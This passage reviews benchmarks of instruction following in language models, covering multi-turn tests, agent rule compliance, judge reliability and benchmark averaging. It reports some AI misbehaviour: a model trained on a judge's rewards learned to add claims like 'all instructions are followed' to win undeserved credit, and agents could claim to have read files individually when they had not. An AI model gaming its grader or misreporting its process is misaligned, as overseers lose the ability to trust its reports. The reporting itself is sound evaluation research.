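Most models, weak or strong, passed about a third as many tasks with three constraints as with one, but they did better than *p*<sup>n</sup> predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the individual constraints in the three-constraint tasks. If failures were unrelated, it would have passed 0.423<sup>3</sup> = 7.6% of those tasks, but it passed 15.3%. On average, models exceeded the formula's prediction by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making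 all their constraints hard to meet, so that failures tend to occur together.

Unlike in Harada's tests, individual constraints did not become harder to meet as others were added. On average, models met 33.4% of constraints in tasks with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three. The filtering may explain the difference. The strong model is more likely to fail all eight attempts when a combination includes a very hard constraint, so the combinations that remained may contain easier constraints. Harada and colleagues kept the tasks fixed, so theirs is the better test of whether adding constraints makes each one harder to meet.

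Conversation length made no detectable difference. Models passed about as often after ten turns as after four, and they met constraints from the first message as often as recent ones. Much longer conversations may be different. In *SEQUOR*, the benchmark Canaverde and colleagues built from real users' constraints, accuracy fell over 50 turns, and it fell most when users kept adding constraints.

### What reasoning changes

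Reasoning raised scores a great deal. Turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the program-graded tasks, and Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1% at its highest. Reasoning also lengthened the two Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens per response to between 5,300 and 6,100.

The commercial models in the table ran with reasoning on, and most of the open ones ran with it off. At 37.6%, Qwen3.5 27B would move from ninth place to second. A buyer who used the main results to compare it with Claude Opus 4.6 would be comparing different settings as well as different models.

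### Do IFBench scores carry over?

The researchers also ran seven of the open models on IFBench. The rank correlation with ComplexIF was 0.82 for strict prompt-level accuracy, the IFBench measure most like ComplexIF's, and above 0.9 for the other three measures. Scores were a third to a half lower on ComplexIF than on IFBench. Gemma 4 31B, for example, got 51.0% on IFBench and 27.5% on ComplexIF. The drop may not be due to the conversation, since ComplexIF also has a different mix of constraints and often more of them per task.

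Some failures matter much more to the user than others. In one task, the user wanted a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", which many readers would accept. In another task, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) said that the assistant's knowledge of social media trends stopped in early 2023 and that it should admit this when asked about later ones. When the user asked which hashtags were popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently presented a current list, which someone could use to plan a product launch.

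The rubric tasks are closer to what people usually ask for. Models met 90.6% of the criteria, but on average they missed at least one criterion in more than a third of the tasks. Whether users would notice depends on which criterion the model missed.

### When users reveal what they want bit by bit

In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies in advance, so most models taking the test never have to deal with their own. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models on conversations containing their own replies, which is harder. They split complete prompts for six kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and summarising, into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model replied each time.

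The tenant might begin with "Write an email to my landlord", then mention the broken heating, the date and the word limit in separate messages. By the third message, the model may already have written two emails based on guesses.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the prompt was split over several messages than when it was given complete. Splitting a prompt also changes its wording, and that alone can make a model fail. To check for this, the researchers gave the models all the pieces in one message. Performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so most of the loss came from spreading the details over several messages.

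The models could still give good answers. Their performance in the best tenth of conversations fell by only about 15%, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. They often guessed missing details to propose a full solution too early, then kept building on it after the user supplied the real ones. Collecting all the requirements and starting a new conversation with them can avoid this problem.

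These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may recover better from a wrong guess. ComplexIF's results for newer models don't show whether they do, because its fixed replies keep the conversation on course. The users were also simulated, and a real person might object to a wrong guess immediately.

### Rules that an agent would follow anyway

Agents, which act through tools over many steps, often work under dozens of standing rules. A software team might require a certain style of comment or a test run after every change. An agent that runs the test may be following the rule or doing what it would have done without it.

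Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Harness-IF*. They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules, and ran every job three times. A program or a judge model checked the record of the agent's actions against each rule. They report ordinary accuracy over all the rules and against-prior accuracy, which counts only rules that go against the agent's default behaviour.

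To find those defaults, they ran nine models, some of which were also in the main test, on tasks with the rule left out. A rule got a label from this experiment if at least five models behaved the same way. The experiment labeled 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and many of the other labels are based on the researchers' judgment.

Rules that oppose the default account for 51.7% of all verdicts. The last column uses this share to estimate accuracy on the remaining verdicts for six of the models.

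| Model | All rules | Rules against the default | Other rules (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 87% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 83% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 78% |

All 12 models were 3.6 to 7.4 points less accurate on rules that opposed their defaults than they were overall. The gap between these rules and the rest is about twice as large, because overall accuracy includes both.

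Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points overall, but they are practically tied on rules that require a change in behaviour. Opus's lead seems to come mostly from rules that match its default behaviour or don't conflict with it. That still benefits a team with conventional preferences. But people often write a rule because they want something unusual, and the middle column is the better guide for them.

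The exact figures are uncertain. The judge model was used in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't consider the differences between neighbouring models reliable. The main finding is more certain, because when only the programs' verdicts are counted, the gap still appears for all 12 models and is larger on average.

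Where a rule appears can matter too. In a separate experiment with nine older models, the researchers put conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's instructions. The models tended to follow rules in the system prompt, the project's files and the user's message over rules in descriptions of tools and skills.

### Finishing the job while ignoring the instructions

A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent follows to do a certain kind of work. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills. They tested 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with and without the relevant skill. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave each result up to 100 points for completing the task and up to 100 for following the skill's instructions.

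| Model | Task completion, with skill | Instructions followed, without skill | Instructions followed, with skill | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 28.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 11.4 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 59.0 | 18.9 |
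| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 50.0 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 6.6 |

With a skill, 14 of the 19 combinations scored above 90 for task completion, but their scores for instruction following ranged from 60.1 to 88.0. Kimi K2.6 trailed Opus 4.8 by 5.5 points on task completion and by 27.9 on instruction following.

The column for work without the skill shows how much of the score comes from default behaviour. Opus 4.8 scored 59.8 points for instruction following without having seen the instructions. Reading them raised Sonnet 4.6's score the most of the seven models and Kimi K2.6's only a little.

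Task completion still ranks the models in nearly the same order as instruction following, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the published scores across all 19 combinations. A buyer who looked only at completion would usually pick the model that also follows instructions better, but would badly underestimate the difference. Some very weak models help keep the correlation high, as they do with IFEval and votes.

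Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were too easy to separate strong models on completion. The two scores also overlap. One task is to repair a script that fails because it uses an outdated command. Using the new command counts as following the skill's instructions, but it is also necessary for the script to work. The judge may also have been biased because it graded its own work and that of other Claude models. The researchers work for Tessl, a company whose public registry of skills supplied the data.

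How much the gap matters to a user depends on the instruction. An unusual file name may be harmless if the program works, but a skipped security check may do no visible harm until much later, and neither a satisfaction rating nor a test of the finished program would reveal it at first.

### Do instructions about process leave a trace?

Some instructions specify how to do the work rather than what to produce. An auditor might tell an agent to open 50 files one at a time, because a quick scan could miss something. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) argues that such process instructions "leave no textual trace" of whether a model obeyed them. An agent could scan all 50 files with one command, say it had read each one, and write the same report as if it had opened them individually. A benchmark that grades only the final text would then be useless for testing this kind of instruction.

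Shin ran 2,031 sessions, mostly on six models, and compared the models' responses with logs of the tools they used. The default prompt, which Shin quotes as "check these files", doesn't ask for the files to be read individually, and none of the six models did so in any of 60 sessions. When the prompt explicitly banned reading files in batches, four of the six complied 90% to 100% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

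Compliance also varied widely with the kind of process:

| Process | Average compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Read files one at a time | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report findings after each file | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The last two processes do leave a trace, because the user can see whether the reports and reasons are there. These two processes also had the highest compliance, which fits Shin's explanation that training rewards models for visible text and not for the steps behind it. The experiments don't test that explanation directly, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

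Shin tested whether people could detect compliance by having nine volunteers classify 29 sessions from the text alone. The majority didn't correctly identify any of the 15 compliant ones. Guessing among the three categories would get about five right, so the volunteers must have favored the wrong categories. Six language models did the same task and averaged between 40% and 53%, with a best result of 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing. With only 29 sessions, the lower end of that range could be luck, but the higher scores suggest that the text contained some clues.

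Shin also offers a mathematical proof that nobody can detect the gap from text. Write *B* for what the model did and *Y* for its text, and split the behaviour into two parts:

*B* = E[*B* | *Y*] + *D*

The first part is the best prediction of the behaviour from the text, and *D* is the remainder. The proof defines the gap as *D* and assumes that *D* is unrelated to the text, so it follows almost immediately that the text can't be used to predict *D*. The proof doesn't establish how large *D* is. If the text were enough to predict the behaviour perfectly, *D* would be zero.

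The evidence supports a narrower claim that the final text is often a poor guide to whether a model followed a process, and sometimes contains no clue. The tool log is a much better guide. Shin reports that a program reading the logs matched human reference judgments at least 95% of the time. A company that keeps its agents' logs can therefore check many process instructions as mechanically as IFEval checks a word limit.

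## Can one test check several abilities at once?

One test can check several abilities at once if each prompt needs all of them, and at least four benchmarks work this way. Passing one of their prompts is better evidence that a response would have helped the user than passing an IFEval or IFBench prompt. But there is little evidence that their overall scores better predict which models people prefer. Only one of the four teams compared its ranking of models with users' votes, and the match was no closer than the one Liu and colleagues found for IFEval.

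Suppose the tenant mentions at the start of a conversation that they work until six on weekdays. Several messages later, they ask for an email of under 100 words offering the landlord two times for a repair visit. To write a useful reply, the model has to recall the working hours, work out which times fit, and stay within the limit. A test that requires all three in one response measures how often a model does them together, which can't be determined from separate test scores or their average.

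### Memory and reasoning in one conversation

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, built 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a message from the user. The model under test writes the next reply. There are four kinds of conversation:

| Kind | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction retention | 69 | The user rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, then later asks for historical films |
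| Inference memory | 113 | The user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergies, then later asks for desserts to make for her |
| Versioned editing | 41 | The user changes a schedule several times, then refers back to an earlier version |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The assistant says to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi, but the user later assumes that only choosing a book is left |

In the dessert example, the last message doesn't mention allergies. The model has to recall them, infer that they matter for desserts, and leave out ingredients such as ground almonds. It also has to give several recipes with all the ingredients listed, as instructed.

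One language model planned each conversation, and another played the user and tried to lead a third model into a mistake. Human editors then changed about a quarter of the text and kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed.

Each conversation has a single yes-or-no question, which a judge model answers after reading only the final reply. For the desserts, the question is whether any recipe contains nuts. When human raters graded the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 41.4%, followed by o1-preview with 37.2%, while GPT-4o got 12.5%. The researchers selected these conversations because the same models did poorly on them, so the low scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary conversations.

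The question also covers only part of what the user wanted. The user asked for recipes, but a reply that only suggested a bowl of strawberries would probably pass because it contains no nuts. A good answer to a prompt can require several abilities even when the grading rule checks only one.

### Requirements the user leaves unsaid

A checklist can cover more of what the user wants, including things they wouldn't think to say. For *TRUEBench*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people used an in-house work assistant at Samsung, then had more than 40 annotators write similar prompts. The public version has 1,329 prompts in 12 languages, for tasks such as drafting reports, translating, and answering questions about tables.

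The annotators wrote a checklist for each prompt. They then read responses from four models and added requirements they had overlooked. A reasoning model checked the lists for wrong, unnecessary or missing items, and the annotators made the corrections.

In one example, the user wants an abbreviation for "Service-agnostic Pipeline for Engineering, Collecting, Training, and Retrieving Everything". The initials of the main words spell SPECTRE, but Qwen2.5-32B suggested "Universal Pipeline for ECTRE". The checklist has three criteria:

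| Criterion | Met? |
| --- | --- |
| The response shortens the name | Yes |
| Every letter in the short form appears in the full name | No |
| The short form is in the same language as the full name | Yes |

The user never stated the second criterion, but anyone who asks for an abbreviation expects it. The response fails because TRUEBench gives credit only if a response meets every criterion. In a multi-turn conversation, every reply has to pass.

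With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, o1 came first of 31 models with 69.07%, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 59.44%. Chance can't explain a ten-point gap on this many prompts. o1 also led in eight of the ten categories, but its overall score hides a large weakness in safety, where it passed only 30.4% of the prompts, compared with 57.0% for the older Claude 3 Sonnet. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

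### Giving priority to what matters most

An all-or-nothing rule penalizes a missing bullet point as heavily as a missing answer. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by separating primary requirements from secondary ones. Its 1,000 Chinese prompts average 4.2 constraints each and are based on about 800,000 chatbot queries and 300,000 examples of standard language tasks.

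One prompt is a request for an overview of the shooting at a Trump rally in July 2024. The two primary requirements are that the response be about the shooting and that it cover the cause, the course of events, the impact and a few other topics. The six secondary requirements include giving the cause in JSON, describing the events in three sentences, and staying under 500 words.

GPT-4o judges whether the response meets each constraint, and the benchmark adds up the results in three ways. Let *m* be the number of prompts and *n*<sub>i</sub> the number of constraints in prompt *i*, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the response meets constraint *j* of that prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint satisfaction rate averages over criteria:

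CSR = (1 ÷ *m*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> [(*s*<sub>i1</sub> + *s*<sub>i2</sub> + … ) ÷ *n*<sub>i</sub>]

The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is all-or-nothing, the same as prompt-level accuracy on IFEval.

The priority satisfaction rate also gives each prompt either 1 or 0, but it tolerates some minor failures. If *A*<sub>i</sub> is the share of secondary requirements that the response meets, then

PSR<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the response meets every primary requirement and 0.5 + 0.5*A*<sub>i</sub> > 0.8, and 0 otherwise

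PSR = (PSR<sub>1</sub> + PSR<sub>2</sub> + … + PSR<sub>m</sub>) ÷ *m*

The condition on *A*<sub>i</sub> means that the response must meet more than 60% of the secondary requirements.

In the tenant's original request for an email to the landlord, the primary requirement is to ask for the heating repair. The secondary requirements are the 100-word limit, the date and the friendly tone. A model might write a friendly email that asks for the repair and mentions 3 March, but is 110 words long.

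| Rule | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing (ISR) | One of four requirements missed | 0 |
| Average over criteria (CSR) | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| Priority (PSR) | 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83, which is above 0.8 | 1 |

The same email fails under the first rule, gets partial credit under the second and passes under the third, the priority rule. A friendly 90-word email that mentions 3 March but not the heating also misses one of the four requirements, so it again scores 0 and 0.75 under the first two rules. It scores 0 under the priority rule because it misses the primary requirement. Only the priority rule gives a higher score to the email that could get the heating repaired than to the one that couldn't.

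This depends on knowing what the user considers important. If the tenant has to paste the email into a form that cuts off text after 100 words, the limit becomes a primary requirement, but annotators who see only the prompt can't know about the form.

The threshold also allows more misses as a prompt adds secondary requirements. A response has to meet all of them if there are one or two, but it can miss one if there are three to five, and two if there are six. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that users tolerate more minor failures when a prompt has many constraints. But the formula builds in this tolerance, so the scores would show it whatever users thought.

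For whole models, the choice of rule made less difference. These are the scores of five strong models:

| Model | CSR | ISR | PSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| o1-preview | 87.0% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

The average and the priority rule rank the five in the same order. The all-or-nothing rule reverses two adjacent pairs, but the two in each pair differ by less than a point on every measure.

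### Prompts and rubrics written by experts

Language models wrote or helped write many of the prompts in *MultiChallenge* and *CFBench*. Human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts in *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), along with a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. The experts came from Surge AI, a company that sells training and test data. For the multi-turn prompts, they held a real conversation with a model and then wrote the last message in response to its replies. The researchers kept only prompts on which a model failed.

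Surge AI (2025) describes one of the conversations, about a weekend in Florida. The user is staying 40 minutes from the city centre and has a dinner reservation there at six. Over the next three messages, the user mentions being pregnant, asks to fit in a massage, moves a museum visit to late Saturday afternoon, and corrects the reservation to 6:15. The user also explains that "by 8pm" means back at the hotel, not leaving the restaurant. The model has to work out that this means leaving dinner by 7:20, while keeping every earlier request in the plan.

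A response passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, as judged by o3-mini. The next table shows how three models did, with reasoning on:

| Kind of prompt | Average criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One message with many instructions | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
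| Instructions in the system prompt | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the three | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

Instructions carried over from earlier turns were harder to follow than those in a single long message, even though their rubrics had fewer criteria. A benchmark of single prompts would not have shown this difference.

The researchers also published a rubric that they used to train a judge. It was written for a user's request for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, sorted by duration, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The response met six of the seven criteria, but its headers were only bold. It fails under an all-or-nothing rule, although many hikers would be happy with it.

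None of the seven criteria checks whether the trails exist or the times are right, so a response could invent both and still pass. *AdvancedIF* deliberately avoids prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy, to concentrate on instruction following. It therefore tests instruction following, memory and some reasoning together, but leaves out the check for a correct answer that *KCIF* includes.

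Surge AI argues that the instructions people give and those a Python program can check "have almost no overlap". The company has a commercial interest in this claim, and the claim is exaggerated, because users in *WildIFEval* ask for tables and length limits, which a program can check.

### Comparisons with people's judgments

All four teams argue that their prompts are realistic, and all four compared at least some of their grading with human judgments. But the comparisons mostly test whether a judge model applies the criteria correctly. They don't show whether users would be satisfied with the responses that pass.

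| Benchmark | What the researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MultiChallenge* | Passes and failures, with trained raters' decisions | 94% agreement |
| *TRUEBench* | Passes and failures on 150 responses, with three evaluators' majority vote | Cohen's kappa of 0.47 |
| *TRUEBench* | Ranking of 24 models, with Chatbot Arena votes | Rank correlation of 0.744 |
| *CFBench* | Priority scores on 100 responses, with three experts' ratings | Cohen's kappa of 0.77 |
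| *AdvancedIF* | A judge's decisions on each criterion, with annotators' decisions | F1 score of 0.72 |

(An F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. The maximum is 1.)

The 94% agreement for *MultiChallenge* is less impressive than it looks. The six models passed only about 23% of the time on average, so a judge that marked every response as a fail would have agreed with the raters about 77% of the time.

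The *TRUEBench* evaluators came closest to judging as users would, because they saw no checklist and decided for themselves whether each response was acceptable. They agreed only moderately with the benchmark, though slightly more than with three other ways of using a judge model (kappas between 0.31 and 0.43). However, they worked for the same company as the researchers and hadn't needed the answers themselves.

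*CFBench* is the only one of the four with a grading rule based on user feedback. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of 0.8 from how satisfied users were with responses, but this doesn't show whether the finished score predicts satisfaction. The kappa of 0.77 comes from responses by a single small model, Qwen2-7B, so it may not hold for stronger models.

Only the comparison with Chatbot Arena shows how closely one of these benchmarks' model rankings match people's preferences. Park and colleagues don't say which rank correlation they used. If it is Spearman's, the 95% interval around their correlation of 0.744 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. IFEval's correlation of about 0.9 comes from different models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the more realistic test predicts votes better.

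The correlation fell from 0.744 with all-or-nothing grading to 0.627 with partial credit for each criterion, which suggests that one broken requirement can spoil a response for users. But the all-or-nothing scores also correlated better with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro (0.93) and GPQA Diamond (0.91), so the stricter rule may just separate capable models from weaker ones more clearly. Either way, *TRUEBench*'s rankings are closer to those of the knowledge tests than to those of voters.

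A test of work assistants may be sound even if its scores correlate weakly with Arena votes. Someone summarising a meeting in Polish may not need the same things as an Arena visitor trying out two chatbots. To find out whether the test predicts experience at work, researchers would need ratings from people who used the models for such tasks.

The best evidence for testing several abilities together is still that WildBench scores closely match votes in *RSI Arena*. But a combined test can miss things users care about. GPT-5 scored high on *MultiChallenge* and still drew complaints about its tone, which the benchmark doesn't grade.

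### How often judge models are wrong

All four benchmarks rely on a judge model, so their scores are only as good as its decisions. *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (2023) was one of the first studies to compare automatic metrics of instruction following with human ratings. Its dataset, riSum, has 300 pairs, each made up of a document and an instruction for summarising it. Each pair has three answers, and three people rated each answer.

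Later benchmarks gave judges more help. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues showed a judge the whole conversation and described what counts as a failure, it agreed with human raters 37% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when the judge answered one simple question about the final reply. That question already included the difficult part, such as realising that an allergy matters.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests judges more systematically. For each of 842 instructions, one model wrote eight responses, and people or programs checked which constraints each response met. The researchers counted one response as better than another only if it met all the constraints the other met and at least one more. The judge has to decide on every constraint itself, and the test then compares its ranking of the responses with the correct one.

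The last column of the next table is a rough estimate calculated from the two F1 scores. The calculation treats them as if they came from one large set of decisions, but the published scores are averages.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Kendall's tau for the ranking | Wrong decisions (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 14% |
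| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 26% |

The judges were fairly good at recognising when a response met a constraint, but much worse at spotting when it broke one. This is a serious weakness because a benchmark separates strong models mainly by the few constraints they break. Canaverde and colleagues found the opposite bias in a judge that too often rejected responses written to meet a constraint. A judge's bias probably depends on how obvious the failures are, so researchers need to check it for each benchmark.

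The judges did best at checking numbers and formats. They did worst, and trailed people the most, at checking style and whether a response fit the situation. Benchmarks need judges most for these last two, because a program can already check many numbers and formats. The judges also did worse on instructions with many constraints, in longer conversations, and on responses from stronger models.

An all-or-nothing rule makes these errors matter more. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response has met, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 18% of perfect responses with ten criteria each, since 0.98<sup>10</sup> is about 0.82. A judge that overlooks broken constraints will instead pass bad responses. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a model's average score but still leave many individual results wrong.

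Splitting the task into criteria helps. DeepSeek-V3.2's tau was 0.40 when it checked each constraint on a list, but 0.29 when it compared whole responses without the list. Without a list, judges did especially badly when the user's message conflicted with the system prompt, which should take priority. *IF-RewardBench* reports a tau of −0.57 for GLM-4.6 on prompts from a collection with many such conflicts. This is far worse than guessing, because the judge tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt.

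Models can also learn to mislead a judge. When He and colleagues trained a model using a judge model's decisions as the reward, it began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it undeserved credit. They responded by adding two criteria, one against such self-praise and one against responses that break off early. A benchmark whose judge has the same weakness would overrate a model trained this way.

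### Does a better judge lead to better responses?

*IF-RewardBench* includes a practical test of judge models. A model wrote eight responses to each of 300 new prompts from an online chat service. The judge models picked the best response to each prompt, and people then checked which constraints it met.

The 12 judges that used checklists picked responses that met between 80.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 85.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the constraints. Across these judges, the published results give a rank correlation of 0.88 between a judge's tau on the benchmark and the share of constraints its picks met. Judges that do better on the benchmark therefore tend to pick more compliant responses to real prompts.

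The gain was small, however. Gemini 3 Flash had a tau of 0.57 and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.09, but the responses they picked differed in score by just 4.4 points. The test again measured constraint satisfaction. Nobody asked the people who sent the prompts which response they preferred, so the test doesn't show that a better judge makes users more satisfied.

### Finding out why a response failed

The main drawback of combining abilities is that a failure doesn't show which one the model lacked. If a model suggests an almond cake to the user with the allergic girlfriend, it may have failed to recall the allergy, to apply it to the desserts, or to recognize that almonds are nuts. Each problem would need a different fix, but the result on *MultiChallenge* is the same in all three cases.

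One reply is that a benchmark can publish results for each criterion as well as the overall pass rate. In the abbreviation example, the failed criterion shows what was wrong with the response. Across many prompts, such results could show that a model usually gets the content right but often ignores limits on length. *CFBench* reports results by type of constraint and finds, for example, that all the leading models did poorly on word and sentence counts.

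Reporting results by type of prompt also helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview overall on *MultiChallenge*, mainly because it passed 58.6% of the conversations that tested instruction retention, while o1-preview passed 34.3%. On versioned editing, o1-preview led by 39.0% to 24.4%, but that gap could be due to chance because there are only 41 such conversations.

Criterion-level results show which requirement a response missed, but not always why. If the Florida plan has the user leaving dinner at 7:45, the model may have forgotten the 40-minute drive or miscalculated the time. A developer can check by repeating the drive time in the last message. If the model then gets the departure time right, it had probably forgotten the drive. If it still gets the time wrong, it probably miscalculated. The same method works for the almond cake.

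Buyers need this diagnosis less, because the user gets a bad response whatever the cause. The overall pass rate is more useful to a buyer, provided the checklist covers what users need and the judge applies it correctly.

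## Does averaging several benchmarks predict user judgments better?

Averaging IFEval with a second benchmark sometimes predicts people's votes better than IFEval alone, but the gains are small. For the average to help, the second benchmark must correlate fairly well with votes, and its errors must differ from IFEval's. Public indexes average many more tests into one number, and their rankings depend partly on weights the publisher chose.

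### Pairing IFEval with another benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested this on the 23 models that they had compared with Arena votes. They averaged each model's rank on IFEval, with loose grading, and its rank on another benchmark. Using ranks avoids the problem that a point on one benchmark may be worth more than a point on another. They compared the resulting order with the style-controlled Arena leaderboard.

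| Second benchmark | Rank correlation with votes, alone | Averaged with loose IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, labels from GPT-4o | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 | 0.911 |
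| HelpSteer3 | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 |

(In the first row, GPT-4o compares each model's responses to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of a fixed model, reading every pair in both orders.)

All ten benchmarks predicted user judgments better when averaged with IFEval than on their own. But loose IFEval alone had a correlation of 0.919 with those judgments, and only six of the ten averages beat that. Adding MixEval, which mostly tests knowledge, made the prediction worse.

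Even the successful averages gained little. With 23 models, a single model ranked seven places out of position could account for most of the increase from 0.919 to 0.946. The best figure, 0.958, is the highest of ten attempts on the same models, so it would probably be lower on new ones.

### Why AlignEval and IFEval work well together

AlignEval, which tests models as judges, has 2,671 items. Each contains an Arena-Hard prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a strong judge preferred. Liu and colleagues first had GPT-4o compare each pair in both orders, and discarded the pairs on which its preference changed. This removed about half of the pairs. They think this was mostly because the responses were too similar or the judge was guessing.

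The benchmark relies on the finding that models that are good at judging responses also tend to write good ones. When GPT-4o assessed both skills in 15 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard's prompts. Without the filtering, the correlation was 0.793.

Liu and colleagues compare judging to planning, because it requires knowing what a good response looks like. They compare IFEval to execution. One model might recognise a good email but be unable to keep its own under 100 words, while another might keep to the limit without knowing what makes an email good. If so, each benchmark would overrate some models that the other underrates, and averaging the scores would partly cancel out these errors.

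The published scores contain several such cases. The next table shows ranks among the 23 models, using the Claude version of AlignEval. Tied models share a rank.

| Model | Votes | IFEval | AlignEval | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 4.5 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 17 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |

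For the first three models, the two benchmarks err in opposite directions, so their average is close to the voters' ranking. Both benchmarks rank GPT-4o too low, which averaging can't correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first place on AlignEval may partly reflect bias, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels. In the version with GPT-4o's labels, an earlier GPT-4o comes second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops to tenth. IFEval has no judge model, so averaging with it reduces the effect of this bias. Averaging also makes cheating harder, because a developer who trained a model to judge well without improving its responses would still need it to write responses that pass IFEval. This protection is limited, since developers can train for IFEval's checks too.

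A standard formula helps explain why some pairs do better than others. If two benchmarks have correlations *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> with votes and a correlation *s* with each other, their average should have a correlation of

*r*<sub>avg</sub> = (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ √(2 + 2*s*)

The average does best when *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are high and *s* is low. The formula is meant for scores on a common scale, so it is only approximate for ranks, but it comes close to the published results:

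| Second benchmark | Correlation with votes | Correlation with IFEval | Predicted for the average | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignEval, Claude's labels | 0.885 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.900 |

MixEval predicts votes better than AlpacaEval does, but adding it to IFEval improves the average less because it overlaps more with IFEval. AlignEval overlaps with IFEval about as much as MixEval does, but adding it helps because it predicts the votes more closely.

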